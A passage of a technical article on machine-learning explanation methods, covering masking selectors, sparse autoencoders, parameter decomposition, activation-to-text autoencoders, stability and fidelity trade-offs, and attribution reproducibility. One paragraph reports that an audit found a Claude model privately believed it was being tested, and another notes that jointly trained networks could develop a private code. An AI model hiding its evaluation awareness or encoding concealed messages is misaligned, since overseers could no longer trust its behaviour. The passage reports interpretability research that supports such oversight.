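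*Hide&Seek* presents a method of the same name that removes the marker by replacing each feature xⱼ with mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ, where mⱼ is a mask value between 0 and 1 and x̂ⱼ is a random draw of that feature from the data. The loss is the prediction error plus (λ/d) Σ mⱼ, an L1 penalty averaged over d features. Because a high λ early in training can trap the networks in a poor solution, λ starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time. The method found the switch in 100% of cases at the median and took 5 seconds, compared with 79 minutes for INVASE.

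The guarantee against leakage holds only for masks of exactly 0 or 1 and for conditional draws. The software uses fractional masks and marginal draws, so a predictor might in principle use an unlikely combination of feature values as a sign that something is hidden. Ellinson and colleagues found no sign of this, even with correlations of 0.9 between features. On real credit-card data with synthetic labels, their method beat INVASE on all three tasks with a switch, but on one task without a switch it found only 67% of the important features, while INVASE found them all.

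### Masks that collapse to zero

The security model avoids answer codes because it learns a fixed set of masks and applies all of them to every input, so the masks cannot contain information about a particular website. But training can still satisfy the penalties with masks that select nothing, as happened on the phishing data when the researchers removed the term that keeps the masks different.

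For each mask value m, one term of the loss is m²(1 − m)², which is zero at 0 and 1 and so favours values near either. The sparsity term adds c·m², where c is its relative weight. Without the sparsity term, minimizing the first term moves values below 1/2 to 0 and values above 1/2 to 1. As c grows, this threshold rises, and once c exceeds 1/8, minimizing the sum of the two terms drives m to 0 from any starting value, so only the other losses can keep a feature in.

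The missing term adds up the cosine similarity of every pair of masks, which is 0 for masks with no features in common and 1 for identical masks. It therefore penalises masks for selecting the same features. Without it, the model also predicted a single class in one of the fidelity tests. Removing the sparsity term made the explanations longer, as expected, and reduced fidelity on several data sets.

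### Sparse autoencoders

The same penalties can shorten an account of what happens inside a network. As a language model processes a word, each layer produces an activation, a list of often thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For an activation a, it computes

f = ReLU(W a + b) and â = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

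where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W, b and c are learned numbers, each dᵢ is a learned direction and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. The standard loss is

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The directions must have length 1. Otherwise the optimiser could halve every strength and double every direction, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. The L1 term also shrinks the strengths, which is why many newer autoencoders instead keep the K features with the largest strengths and set the rest to zero.

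This loss measures fidelity by comparing an internal vector with its reconstruction, whereas LIME's loss compares outputs. No term in the loss concerns what a feature means, so researchers label each feature afterwards, for example as "legal language", by looking at the texts that activate it.

A small reconstruction error can still make the model perform much worse, because the missing part may be what later layers use. The direct test is to replace a with â and run the rest of the model. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a language model as poor as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

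Papers had made the damage look small by reporting loss recovered, a common score that compares the autoencoder with setting the whole activation to zero. Suppose the model's prediction loss is normally 3.0, but 3.3 with the autoencoder and 12 with zeros. The score is then (12 − 3.3)/(12 − 3), or 97%, although a rise of 0.3 can be a serious setback for a language model. One researcher who replied to Bushnaq agreed that the zero baseline gives misleadingly large numbers.

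### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that features with a clear label often fail to activate where they should. A feature for "starts with S" might activate on most such words but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" activates instead.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation for "short" is then s + t.

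| Dictionary | Features active on "short" | Reconstruction error | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and t | Both, with strength 1 each | 0 | 2λ |
| s and a blend of s and t | The blend, with strength 1.41 | 0 | 1.41λ |

The blended dictionary rebuilds every word perfectly and has a lower loss. The autoencoder only has to switch s off whenever t is present, which the formula for f allows. Penalizing the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths doesn't help, because the blend uses one feature where the other dictionary uses two. Absorption arises whenever one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues examined hundreds of autoencoders and concluded that changing their size or sparsity would not be enough to solve the problem.

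As in the ice-cream example, where the temperature could be hidden on warm days without any loss, the penalty rewards leaving out something that the rest of the explanation already implies. A person who uses the "starts with S" feature as a detector will miss "short" without any warning.

### Whether a lower loss means a more useful autoencoder

Absorption does not show up in reconstruction error or sparsity, the two quantities papers usually report. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) therefore built *SAEBench*, which scores autoencoders on eight measures, including how cleanly they separate concepts and whether they help remove knowledge from a model. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of eight designs and found that improvements in reconstruction error and sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks.

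The clearest case was the Matryoshka autoencoder. It requires the first few features of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group, and so on. If the small group contains s but not the blend, switching s off for "short" raises the error, so the loss now penalizes absorption. This design did slightly worse on reconstruction and sparsity but separated concepts much better, by a margin that grew with the size of the dictionary.

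A sparse autoencoder's good score on the usual quality measures can reflect the statistics of text instead of anything the model has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. The scores, including automated ratings of feature interpretability, were broadly similar to those for trained models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained classifiers to detect concepts in activations. Autoencoder features sometimes helped on individual data sets but gave no consistent advantage over simpler methods. Autoencoders trained from different random seeds also learn partly different features.

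Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and describes a new variant that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation.

### Splitting the weights into components

An autoencoder describes what a network represents at one layer, but not how its weights produce the result. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to split the weights themselves into components, using three losses:

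- Faithfulness is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
- Minimality is the change in output when the network runs on only the few components that matter most for the current input.
- Simplicity penalises active components whose matrices have many independent parts, measured by their singular values.

A network with two inputs and two outputs shows why all three are necessary. It computes y₁ = 2x₁ and y₂ = 3x₂, and usually only one input is active at a time.

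| Components | Weights match | Needed when only x₁ is active | Each component simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2x₁ into y₁" and "3x₂ into y₂" | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| The whole network as one component | Yes | 1 | No |
| "x₁ + x₂ into y₁", "x₁ − x₂ into y₁" and "3x₂ into y₂" | Yes | 2 | Yes |

Only the top row does well on every criterion. The whole network would score best if we judged by faithfulness and minimality alone, and the pointless split in the last row would be acceptable if we dropped minimality.

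"Faithfulness" here concerns the weights, unlike in LIME or infidelity, and resembles local accuracy in that the parts must add up to the whole. It can detect differences that output-based losses miss, since two networks with identical outputs can have different weights. But matching the weights is easy, as the table shows, so a perfect faithfulness score doesn't indicate whether the split is good.

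The first experiments used toy networks with known mechanisms. Choosing the most important components was easy to get wrong, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced that step with a learned function that estimates how much each component matters for a given input. Training then scales the unimportant components by random amounts, and if the output changes, the estimate was wrong. As in *Hide&Seek*, the randomness prevents the optimiser from relying on one particular way of removing a part.

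### Translating activations into text

A dictionary feature still needs a label, so some researchers now train networks to write the explanation directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. Both are trained by reinforcement learning to make the reconstruction accurate. The text replaces the sparse code as the bottleneck. According to *natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, the researchers count an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, because nobody knows what an activation really encodes.

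As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the training does not explicitly reward text for being readable or true. The two networks learn together, so they could develop a private code in which words no longer mean what a reader takes them to mean, as can also happen when a selector and a predictor are trained jointly. This is less likely here because both networks start as copies of a model that already uses words in the ordinary way, but it is still possible.

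The evidence so far is encouraging. On three Claude models, the texts became more informative as training went on, for example about a user's occupation when the context implied it. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the texts indicated that the model believed it was being tested when it had not said so. The researchers confirmed their case studies with independent methods. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the texts did better than those without.

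Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, changes the loss so that anyone can check the result by running the model under study once. The trained network writes an example text that should strongly activate a given direction, and its reward is the cosine similarity between that direction and the activations the text produces in the model. It is not trained alongside another network with which it could develop a shared code. On activations it had not seen, it did better than both a search through existing texts and a natural-language autoencoder, and its examples activated 89% of a held-out set of sparse-autoencoder features. The examples show what triggers a direction, but a reader still has to work out what they have in common and what the model uses the direction for.

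These methods fit a wider change of aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure success. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team had long tried to decompose networks completely into interpretable parts and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs reveals less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations.

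Others think the decomposition was unnecessary. Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames much of this mixing on weak tools and on flaws in the early image model that researchers studied. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that model's last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata criticises the field for designing increasingly complex reconstruction losses while usually ignoring the original network. The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in language models are themselves sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they activate. If this holds widely, researchers can measure sparsity in the network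 they want to explain, without training a second one to impose it.

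## Stability across similar inputs and its cost in fidelity

If two loan applicants differ only by one euro of income, people expect nearly the same explanation for both. Stability formalizes this expectation. It can conflict with fidelity, because a model may treat two similar inputs quite differently.

### Three measures that can disagree

All the usual measures compare the explanation E(x) with the explanations E(x′) of nearby inputs x′:

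- The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest value of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, or how much the explanation changes per unit of change in the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed it for explanations.
- The worst-case difference is the largest ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ within a distance r. Yeh and colleagues call it max-sensitivity.
- The average difference is the mean of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖² over random neighbours, as in the experiments of Plumb and colleagues.

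If an explanation changes by at most L per unit, it can change by at most L × r within the distance r, so a low Lipschitz value guarantees a limited worst-case difference. The reverse is not true. The table shows three invented attributions of a single feature, with r = 0.1 and neighbours spread evenly on both sides of x:

| How the attribution changes near x | Lipschitz estimate | Worst-case difference | Average squared difference |
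|---|---|---|---|
| Steps up by 0.01 at a distance of 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| Changes steadily by 1 per unit | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0033 |
| Jumps by 1 for 0.1% of neighbours, the nearest 0.05 away | 20 | 1 | 0.001 |

Each attribution has the worst score on one of the measures. The same thing happens with real methods. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), SHAP was the most stable method by the local Lipschitz estimate, but a method called LPI was more stable on two measures based on the five most important features. LIME appeared to be the least stable but gave the most accurate attributions.

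The Lipschitz estimate is also hard to compute. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had to search for the worst neighbour, with a budget of 200 explanations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. Such a search can miss the worst case, and it can exaggerate the instability of a method that uses random samples. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design because it draws new samples each time it runs. If two runs differ by 0.05 by chance and the inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio is 50, even if the change in the input had no effect.

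### When the model itself changes sharply

In one of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's tests, an image classifier recognised a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. After a barely visible change to the image, the probability was 0.7307, but the gradient explanation looked very different. The model may be responsible for this difference, even though it looks like a fault in the explanation.

The function f(x) = x + sin(100x)/100 rises steadily with a small, fast ripple. Its output is never more than 0.01 away from x, but its slope, 1 + cos(100x), falls from 2 at x = 0 to 0 near x = 0.031. The gradient explanation has to change just as quickly because it follows the model's slope. A tester can distinguish this change from random noise by explaining the same input several times, since any differences between those runs come from the explainer.

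A different attribution of the same model can be stable. With a baseline of 0, the Shapley value of a single feature is f(x) − f(0), which never changes by more than 2 per unit here, while the gradient can change by 100 per unit. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that if the output of a model with d features changes by at most L per unit, its exact Shapley values change by at most 2√d × L per unit. With 100 features and L = 1, the limit is 20. If a program's attributions change faster than that under the same definition of a missing feature, the cause must be its approximation of the Shapley values.

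An explanation's purpose determines whether it should be stable when the model is not. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe an image classifier that uses both the object and some background noise, where the relevant noise differs from image to image. An engineer debugging the classifier needs to see the noise. Someone who wants to learn about the objects themselves needs the aspects that matter consistently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that this second purpose may require an explanation even more stable than the model. Such an explanation risks making a fragile model look dependable.

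### Self-explaining networks

One response is to train a model whose explanations are stable. In the self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, the prediction is a sum of concepts h(x) multiplied by coefficients θ(x), and the coefficients should satisfy

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

for nearby inputs. To encourage this, they add a penalty to the training loss:

L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖,

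where J(x) contains the slopes of the concepts with respect to the input. By the product rule, the gradient of f has one part due to changes in the concepts and another due to changes in the coefficients. Subtracting θᵀJ removes the first part. The penalty is therefore zero wherever the coefficients are locally constant, and there they behave like the true gradient with respect to the concepts.

The product function x₁ × x₂ shows why this can reduce accuracy. If the concepts are the raw features, the coefficients (x₂/2, x₁/2) reproduce the function exactly. At (1, 1) they are (1/2, 1/2), while the gradient is (1, 1), so the penalty is 0.71. Using the gradient as the coefficients would remove the penalty, but the prediction would be 2 instead of 1. A large penalty weight λ therefore pushes the network towards a different function.

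A zero penalty doesn't guarantee stability either. The function |x| has a coefficient of −1 for negative x and +1 for positive x. These coefficients match the gradient at every input except 0, so the penalty would almost always be zero during training, even though the explanation changes sign at 0.

On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at λ = 1, the highest value tested. On two smaller data sets, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a trade-off between stability and accuracy, but the penalty often improved accuracy, probably because it also discouraged overfitting. Their networks' explanations were consistently and substantially more stable than those from the seven post-hoc methods tested.

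This stability score can miss changes in the explanation when the network learns its own concepts. It divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the concept values, so a large change in the concept values improves the score even though the user sees a different explanation. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited this flaw in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. They slightly altered an image of a 9 so that its concept values resembled those of a 2. The network still classified the image as a 9, and the coefficients hardly changed.

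Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, a network that compares each image with learned examples called prototypes. Its coefficients are the same for every input, so its Lipschitz score is zero, the best possible. After the attack, the network still classified a 2 correctly, but the closest prototype was a 0. They suggested extending the stability requirement to the concepts, or training the network on such attacks.

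Research on self-explaining networks has since broadened. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) divides them into five families, according to whether they are based on attributions, functions, concepts, prototypes or rules.

### Training ordinary models to be easier to explain

Plumb and colleagues kept the ordinary network and added a penalty for being hard to approximate. During training, their fidelity regulariser draws m points x′ⱼ around each input, fits a line with coefficients β to the network's outputs at those points, and adds the remaining error,

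(1/m) Σ (f(x′ⱼ) − βᵀx′ⱼ)²,

to the loss. The optimiser then adjusts the network so that a line fits better. The fit needs at least as many points as features, so they also tested a cheaper version that changes one randomly chosen feature at a time.

The table shows the main version on three data sets, with explanations from LIME. Each cell gives the value without and then with the regulariser, and lower is better:

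| Data set | Prediction error | Fidelity error | Stability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 | 0.0047 → 0.0012 |
| Red wine quality | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.0330 → 0.0025 | 0.00130 → 0.00007 |
| Release years of songs | 0.583 → 0.557 | 0.117 → 0.029 | 0.0368 → 0.0017 |

Stability improved although the penalty targets only fidelity. If one line fits the model well across a region, LIME will find nearly the same line for every input in that region. Fidelity and stability can therefore improve together when the model can change. Standard penalties on the size of the network's weights had no significant effect on either.

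Their stability regulariser is cruder. It adds

(1/m) Σ (f(x′ⱼ) − f(x))²,

which penalises changes in the output instead of changes in the explanation. The linear function 100x has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient explanation is perfectly stable, but with neighbours up to 0.05 away its penalty is 8.3. The ripple sin(100x)/100 has a slope that swings between −1 and 1, but its penalty is at most 0.0004.

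On handwritten digits, this regulariser lowered the stability loss of gradient explanations from 6.94 to 0.0008, while accuracy stayed at 99%. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the loss also falls when all attributions shrink. Making every gradient 93 times smaller would produce the same drop without making the gradients more consistent relative to their size. However, Plumb and colleagues report that the new explanations looked much better and focused on pen strokes.

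Plumb and colleagues also tested usefulness directly. Participants had to raise a model's predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, with a new explanation after each step. The 54 participants in the final analysis needed 8.00 steps on average with the regularised model and 11.45 with the ordinary one. Of these participants, 28 found the regularised model's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary model's, and 15 had no preference. Most of those who preferred the ordinary model cared about how quickly they could reach the target. The researchers suspect that these participants were lucky, because the ordinary model's predicted price could jump unexpectedly into the target range. The study doesn't show whether fidelity or stability made the difference, since the regulariser improves both.

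Plumb and colleagues compared their method with a self-explaining network on breast-cancer data. When they raised their penalty weight until both models were about equally accurate, LIME's explanations were more faithful to their regularised model, with a fidelity error of 0.0035 against 0.013 for the self-explaining network. But a self-explaining network produces its own explanations, so it doesn't need LIME. Those explanations had a fidelity error of 0.00003 but were less stable, with a stability loss of 0.0021 against 0.00002 for LIME's explanations of the regularised model.

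### SmoothGrad and the scale of fidelity

Someone explaining a model already in use usually can't retrain it, but can average its gradients over noisy copies of the input, as in *SmoothGrad* (2017). This averaging also works with other gradient-based methods. For the rippled function, averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 narrows the range of slopes from 0–2 to 0.86–1.14.

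*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's explanation changes by at most G/(2σ) per unit of change in the input, where G is the model's largest gradient and σ is the width of the noise. Doubling σ halves this limit. The same limit holds for C-LIME, a variant of LIME.

Averaging can lower or raise fidelity, depending on the changes the explanation should predict. At x = 0 the rippled function has a slope of 2, which is correct for tiny changes. But if x rises by 0.5, the output also rises by about 0.5. The exact slope predicts a rise of 1, while the average slope of 1 predicts a rise of 0.5, which is almost right. This is how Yeh and colleagues could show that restrained smoothing, under certain conditions, improves stability without increasing infidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that the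 real conflict is between fidelity at the input and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones. But stability isn't sufficient evidence of fidelity, because a method that gives the same explanation for every input is perfectly stable for any model. The survey *What Makes a Good Explanation?* cites evidence that averaging over a region can drastically reduce fidelity. It describes adversarial retraining, which smooths the model's own gradients, as a way to improve both stability and fidelity.

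The added noise can also produce inputs outside the valid range, such as pixels brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's explanations to these inputs.

### More smoothing without more stability

Tadesse and colleagues varied the noise width δ on simple functions and measured both properties. Fidelity loss was the squared distance between the explanation and the gradient, and stability loss was the squared difference between the explanations of two inputs, added up over all pairs. On some functions, more noise did not buy more stability. The calculation is easy to repeat for two inputs and one feature, using the exact average gradient:

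| Function and inputs | Slopes at δ = 0 | Slopes at δ = 1 | Fidelity loss | Stability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin x at 0 and π | 1 and −1 | 0.61 and −0.61 | 0 → 0.31 | 4 → 1.47 |
| x³ at 1 and 2 | 3 and 12 | 6 and 15 | 0 → 18 | 81 → 81 |
| eˣ at 0 and 1 | 1 and 2.72 | 1.65 and 4.48 | 0 → 3.53 | 2.95 → 8.03 |

For the sine wave, the explanations lose some fidelity and gain some stability, as expected. For the cubic, the noise adds 3δ² to every slope, so the explanations become less accurate but the differences between them stay the same. For the exponential, the noise multiplies every slope by the same factor, so both the fidelity loss and the stability loss increase. The upper bound of G/(2σ) does not rule out these results, because the gradients of the cubic and the exponential have no maximum.

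Tadesse and colleagues weighted all pairs of inputs equally in this experiment, even distant pairs, which is an odd way to measure stability across similar inputs. The results for the cubic and the exponential would hold under a stricter weighting, since the noise changes near and distant slopes in the same way.

### Choosing the balance directly

Their alternative, property-optimised explanations, leaves the model unchanged and treats the attributions themselves as the unknowns. For a fixed set of inputs xₙ with attributions wₙ, it minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

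- fidelity, Σ‖wₙ − ∇f(xₙ)‖²;
- stability, the sum of ‖wₙ − wₘ‖² over pairs of inputs, weighted by their similarity;
- smoothness, the squared differences between the attributions of similar features, such as neighbouring pixels;
- complexity, the sum of the attributions' absolute sizes, which is the L1 penalty.

Suppose a model has one feature, and its slopes at two similar inputs are 0 and 2. The explanations are a and b, and the optimiser minimises

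a² + (b − 2)² + λ(b − a)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives b − a = 2/(1 + 2λ), with a and b always averaging 1:

| λ | Explanations (a, b) | Fidelity loss | Stability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2) | 0 | 4 |
| 1/2 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.8, 1.2) | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| Towards infinity | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |

Early gains in stability reduce fidelity less than later ones. Raising λ from 0 to 1/2 removes three quarters of the stability loss and adds 0.5 to the fidelity loss. Removing the remaining quarter adds another 1.5.

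If the inputs are known in advance, an optimiser can solve such problems efficiently. For inputs that arrive later, Tadesse and colleagues treat the gradients as noisy measurements of a smoother function and estimate that function with Gaussian process regression. This keeps explanations consistent across inputs, but it handles fewer kinds of loss.

In the experiments, the method covered the whole range of best compromises between fidelity and stability for most functions. SmoothGrad and LIME did not reliably reach this range, and on the exponential function, changing their noise width could worsen both losses. The new method's success is unsurprising because it minimises the losses used in the comparison. The older methods' failures are more informative because users might reasonably expect a wider neighbourhood to give more stable explanations.

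On photographs, the new method could adjust stability and smoothness separately, whereas SmoothGrad did not improve smoothness. The new method was fast with few features but scales poorly to some problems with many features.

### Who should set λ

The two slopes alone don't determine the best λ. They could come from the rippled function, where 0 and 2 are local fluctuations around a trend of 1. In that case, (1, 1) would be the best explanation for a user who plans a large change. But the slopes could also come from an insurer's model in which each extra year of age adds nothing to the premium before 65 and 2 euros afterwards. Then (1, 1) would be wrong for a customer aged 64 and for one aged 66.

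Whoever will act on the explanation, or someone who represents them, should therefore choose λ. A company that explains its own model has a reason to prefer a high λ, because similar explanations for similar customers make its decisions look principled. An auditor looking for discrimination needs a low λ, since averaging over neighbours can hide a feature that mattered in one case. Tadesse and colleagues want users to adjust the weights themselves, but a loan applicant is unlikely to know what λ = 1/2 means. The meaning also depends on how the formula counts pairs of inputs. If it counts each pair twice instead of once, λ = 1/4 gives the explanations that λ = 1/2 would otherwise give. Reporting both losses, and showing how the explanation changes at other weights, would be more useful to the applicant than the value of λ alone.

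### Which property helped with which task

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested how these properties affect people's decisions. They prepared four types of explanation. One was as faithful as possible, and the other three were as faithful as they could be while also being stable, sparse, or both. The researchers first used small decision trees as simulated users to predict which type would work best for each task.

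The real participants treated imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge could not help them. Each saw one type of explanation, studied 10 examples with correct answers, and then answered 30 questions. Of the 287 people recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left about 10 for each combination of task and explanation.

| Task | Predicted best | Result for all participants |
|---|---|---|
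| Decide whether a doctor used a forbidden trait | Faithful | Faithful beat all the others |
| Decide whether a changed measurement raises or lowers a risk score | Stable | Stable clearly beat only sparse |
| Predict the diagnosis | Faithful or sparse | Faithful clearly beat only sparse and stable |
| Predict the diagnosis under time pressure | Sparse | No significant difference |

The result for forbidden traits is the most convincing. The model's dependence on the trait was often small, and the other types of explanation could leave it out or average it away. For the changed measurements, Nofshin and colleagues used a function with a trend and ripples, much like the one above. At x = 0.031, a stable slope of 1 shows the user that a large increase will raise the output, but a faithful slope of 0 doesn't.

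Of the 17 predicted differences, 7 were significant among all participants and 13 among the top-scoring half. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because selecting the best scorers in each group removes much of the variation that makes differences hard to detect and leaves only about five people per group. For time pressure, the results table shows no significant difference among all participants, but according to the text, sparse explanations beat faithful ones, apparently among the top-scoring half.

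Stable explanations may also have helped because some participants ignored them and worked out the pattern from the training examples instead. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes is easier to ignore, which leaves more attention for the inputs.

These explanations never changed because the study required a stability loss of exactly zero, which is equivalent to an infinite λ. It therefore compared only the two extremes, (0, 2) and (1, 1) in the two-slope example, and did not test whether a compromise such as (0.5, 1.5) would help anyone.

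## Reproducibility: the same explanation after retraining or from another method

Stability concerns how much explanations differ between two similar inputs to one model. An explanation can also change for the same input when someone retrains the model or switches to another explanation method. People expect the explanation to stay the same in both cases. Papers often call both expectations "consistency", which is also the name of the Shapley axiom that a feature must not lose credit when a model relies on it more. That axiom doesn't require explanations to match across retrained models or explanation methods.

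### Two identical features

Suppose a data set records a temperature twice, as x₁ and x₂, from two thermometers that always show the same value. One training run produces model A, which returns x₁. Another produces model B, which returns x₂. The two models make the same prediction for every input in the data. If half the data are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), their Shapley values at (1, 1) depend on what replaces a missing feature:

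| Model | Fixed baseline of (0, 0) | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| A, returns x₁ | (1, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| B, returns x₂ | (0, 1) | (1/4, 1/4) |

Whether the explanations should agree depends on the question. An engineer who maintains model A needs the explanation (1, 0), because a fault in the second thermometer would ruin B's predictions but not affect A's. A scientist who wants to know what predicts the outcome should get the same answer from both models, since the data give no reason to prefer either thermometer. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes these as different goals: explaining one model, and explaining the whole class of models that a training procedure can produce.

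### The Attribution Impossibility

Their theorem concerns rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average absolute Shapley value across a data set. It has four premises:

- **Faithfulness:** if a model gives feature j more credit than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Reproducibility** (they call it stability): one fixed ranking applies to every model that training could produce.
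- **Completeness:** the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.
- **Opposite orders** (they call it the Rashomon property): for any two features in a correlated group, one possible model gives more credit to the first and another gives more to the second.

The thermometer example shows why the premises cannot all hold. Completeness requires ranking one feature above the other, say x₁ above x₂. Reproducibility requires the same ranking for model B. But B uses only x₂, so faithfulness requires ranking x₂ above x₁, which contradicts the first ranking.

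Taken literally, this definition of faithfulness makes completeness unnecessary. It requires ranking x₁ first for model A and x₂ first for model B, so no fixed ranking can satisfy it for both models, even if ties are allowed. Completeness is needed only under a weaker reading, which allows a ranking to report a tie but never to reverse a model's order.

The premise of opposite orders needs the most scrutiny, because correlation alone doesn't guarantee it. Caraker and colleagues derive it for interchangeable features, meaning that swapping them doesn't change the distribution of the data and the training procedure treats them alike. Features that differ in importance can keep their order however strongly they are correlated. In data from the lender Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their ranking never flipped because age contributed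 about three times as much.

### What the machine-checked proof covers

Caraker and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The check shows that the main theorem follows from the premises above without further assumptions, but it does not establish whether a particular kind of model produces opposite orders.

The quantitative results need additional assumptions, up to 16 across the whole project of 305 theorems and lemmas. One result is that in gradient-boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, the favoured feature of a correlated pair gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is their correlation. This assumes that credit is proportional to how often the trees split on a feature, and that the feature chosen first absorbs the signal the two share. At ρ = 0.9 the formula gives 5.26, but the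 measured ratios of split counts ranged from 1.30 to 2.49, depending on tree depth. The claim that ranking a correlated pair amounts to a coin flip also requires assuming that the two features are equally important.

Besides providing certification, Lean exposed two contradictions in the original assumptions, from which any statement could be proved.

### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public data sets, changing only the random seed. They counted a data set as unstable if more than 10% of the models reversed the majority's order for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. By this definition, 52 data sets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

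They consider 68% a lower bound, because a sample of 20 models can miss a pair that flips only slightly more often than the threshold. But the small sample can also cause false alarms. A pair that 5% of all possible models reverse should count as stable, but it has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold in a sample of 20. A data set with 100 such pairs would produce seven or eight false alarms on average, and one is enough for the data set to be classified as "unstable".

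The seed mattered because the training procedure drew a new random 80% of the rows and features for each tree. When Caraker and colleagues turned this sampling off, 50 models with different seeds gave identical rankings. Rankings flipped again when they fixed the seed and varied the training rows, which also change when a company retrains on new records.

### Averaging over 25 models

Their remedy, DASH, trains about 25 models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance across them. In the thermometer example, 13 runs might produce model A and 12 might produce model B, so the averages would be 0.52 and 0.48. The difference of 0.04 is 0.2 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the method reports a tie.

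Features that differ slightly in importance need more models. Let Δ be the true difference in importance and σ the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. For a 5% chance of averaging to the wrong order, the required number is about

2.71 × σ²/Δ².

For two measurements of tumour size in a breast-cancer data set, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula gives 120 models. With 25 models, the order still flipped 29.8% of the time. The paper's summary states that 25 models bring the flip rate below 1%, but in the paper's test on synthetic data the rate was between 3.1% and 3.8%, compared with 16.0% to 18.7% for single models. For exact copies, Δ is zero, so no number of models could make the order stable.

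In a simulation of lending with several correlated income features, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models the bank used for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants. Averaging the explanations across the models gave each applicant one reproducible reason. However, a bank uses only one model to make decisions, and the averaged reason may not be the one that led that model to refuse.

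Each way around the theorem gives up one of its premises:

| Way out | Premise given up | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Explain only the model in use | Reproducibility | Retraining can reverse the ranking |
| Average many models and report ties | Completeness | The ranking may not describe the model in use |
| Always list x₁ first | Faithfulness | The ranking is wrong for half of the equally good models |
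| Remove randomness from training | Opposite orders | New data can still reverse the ranking |
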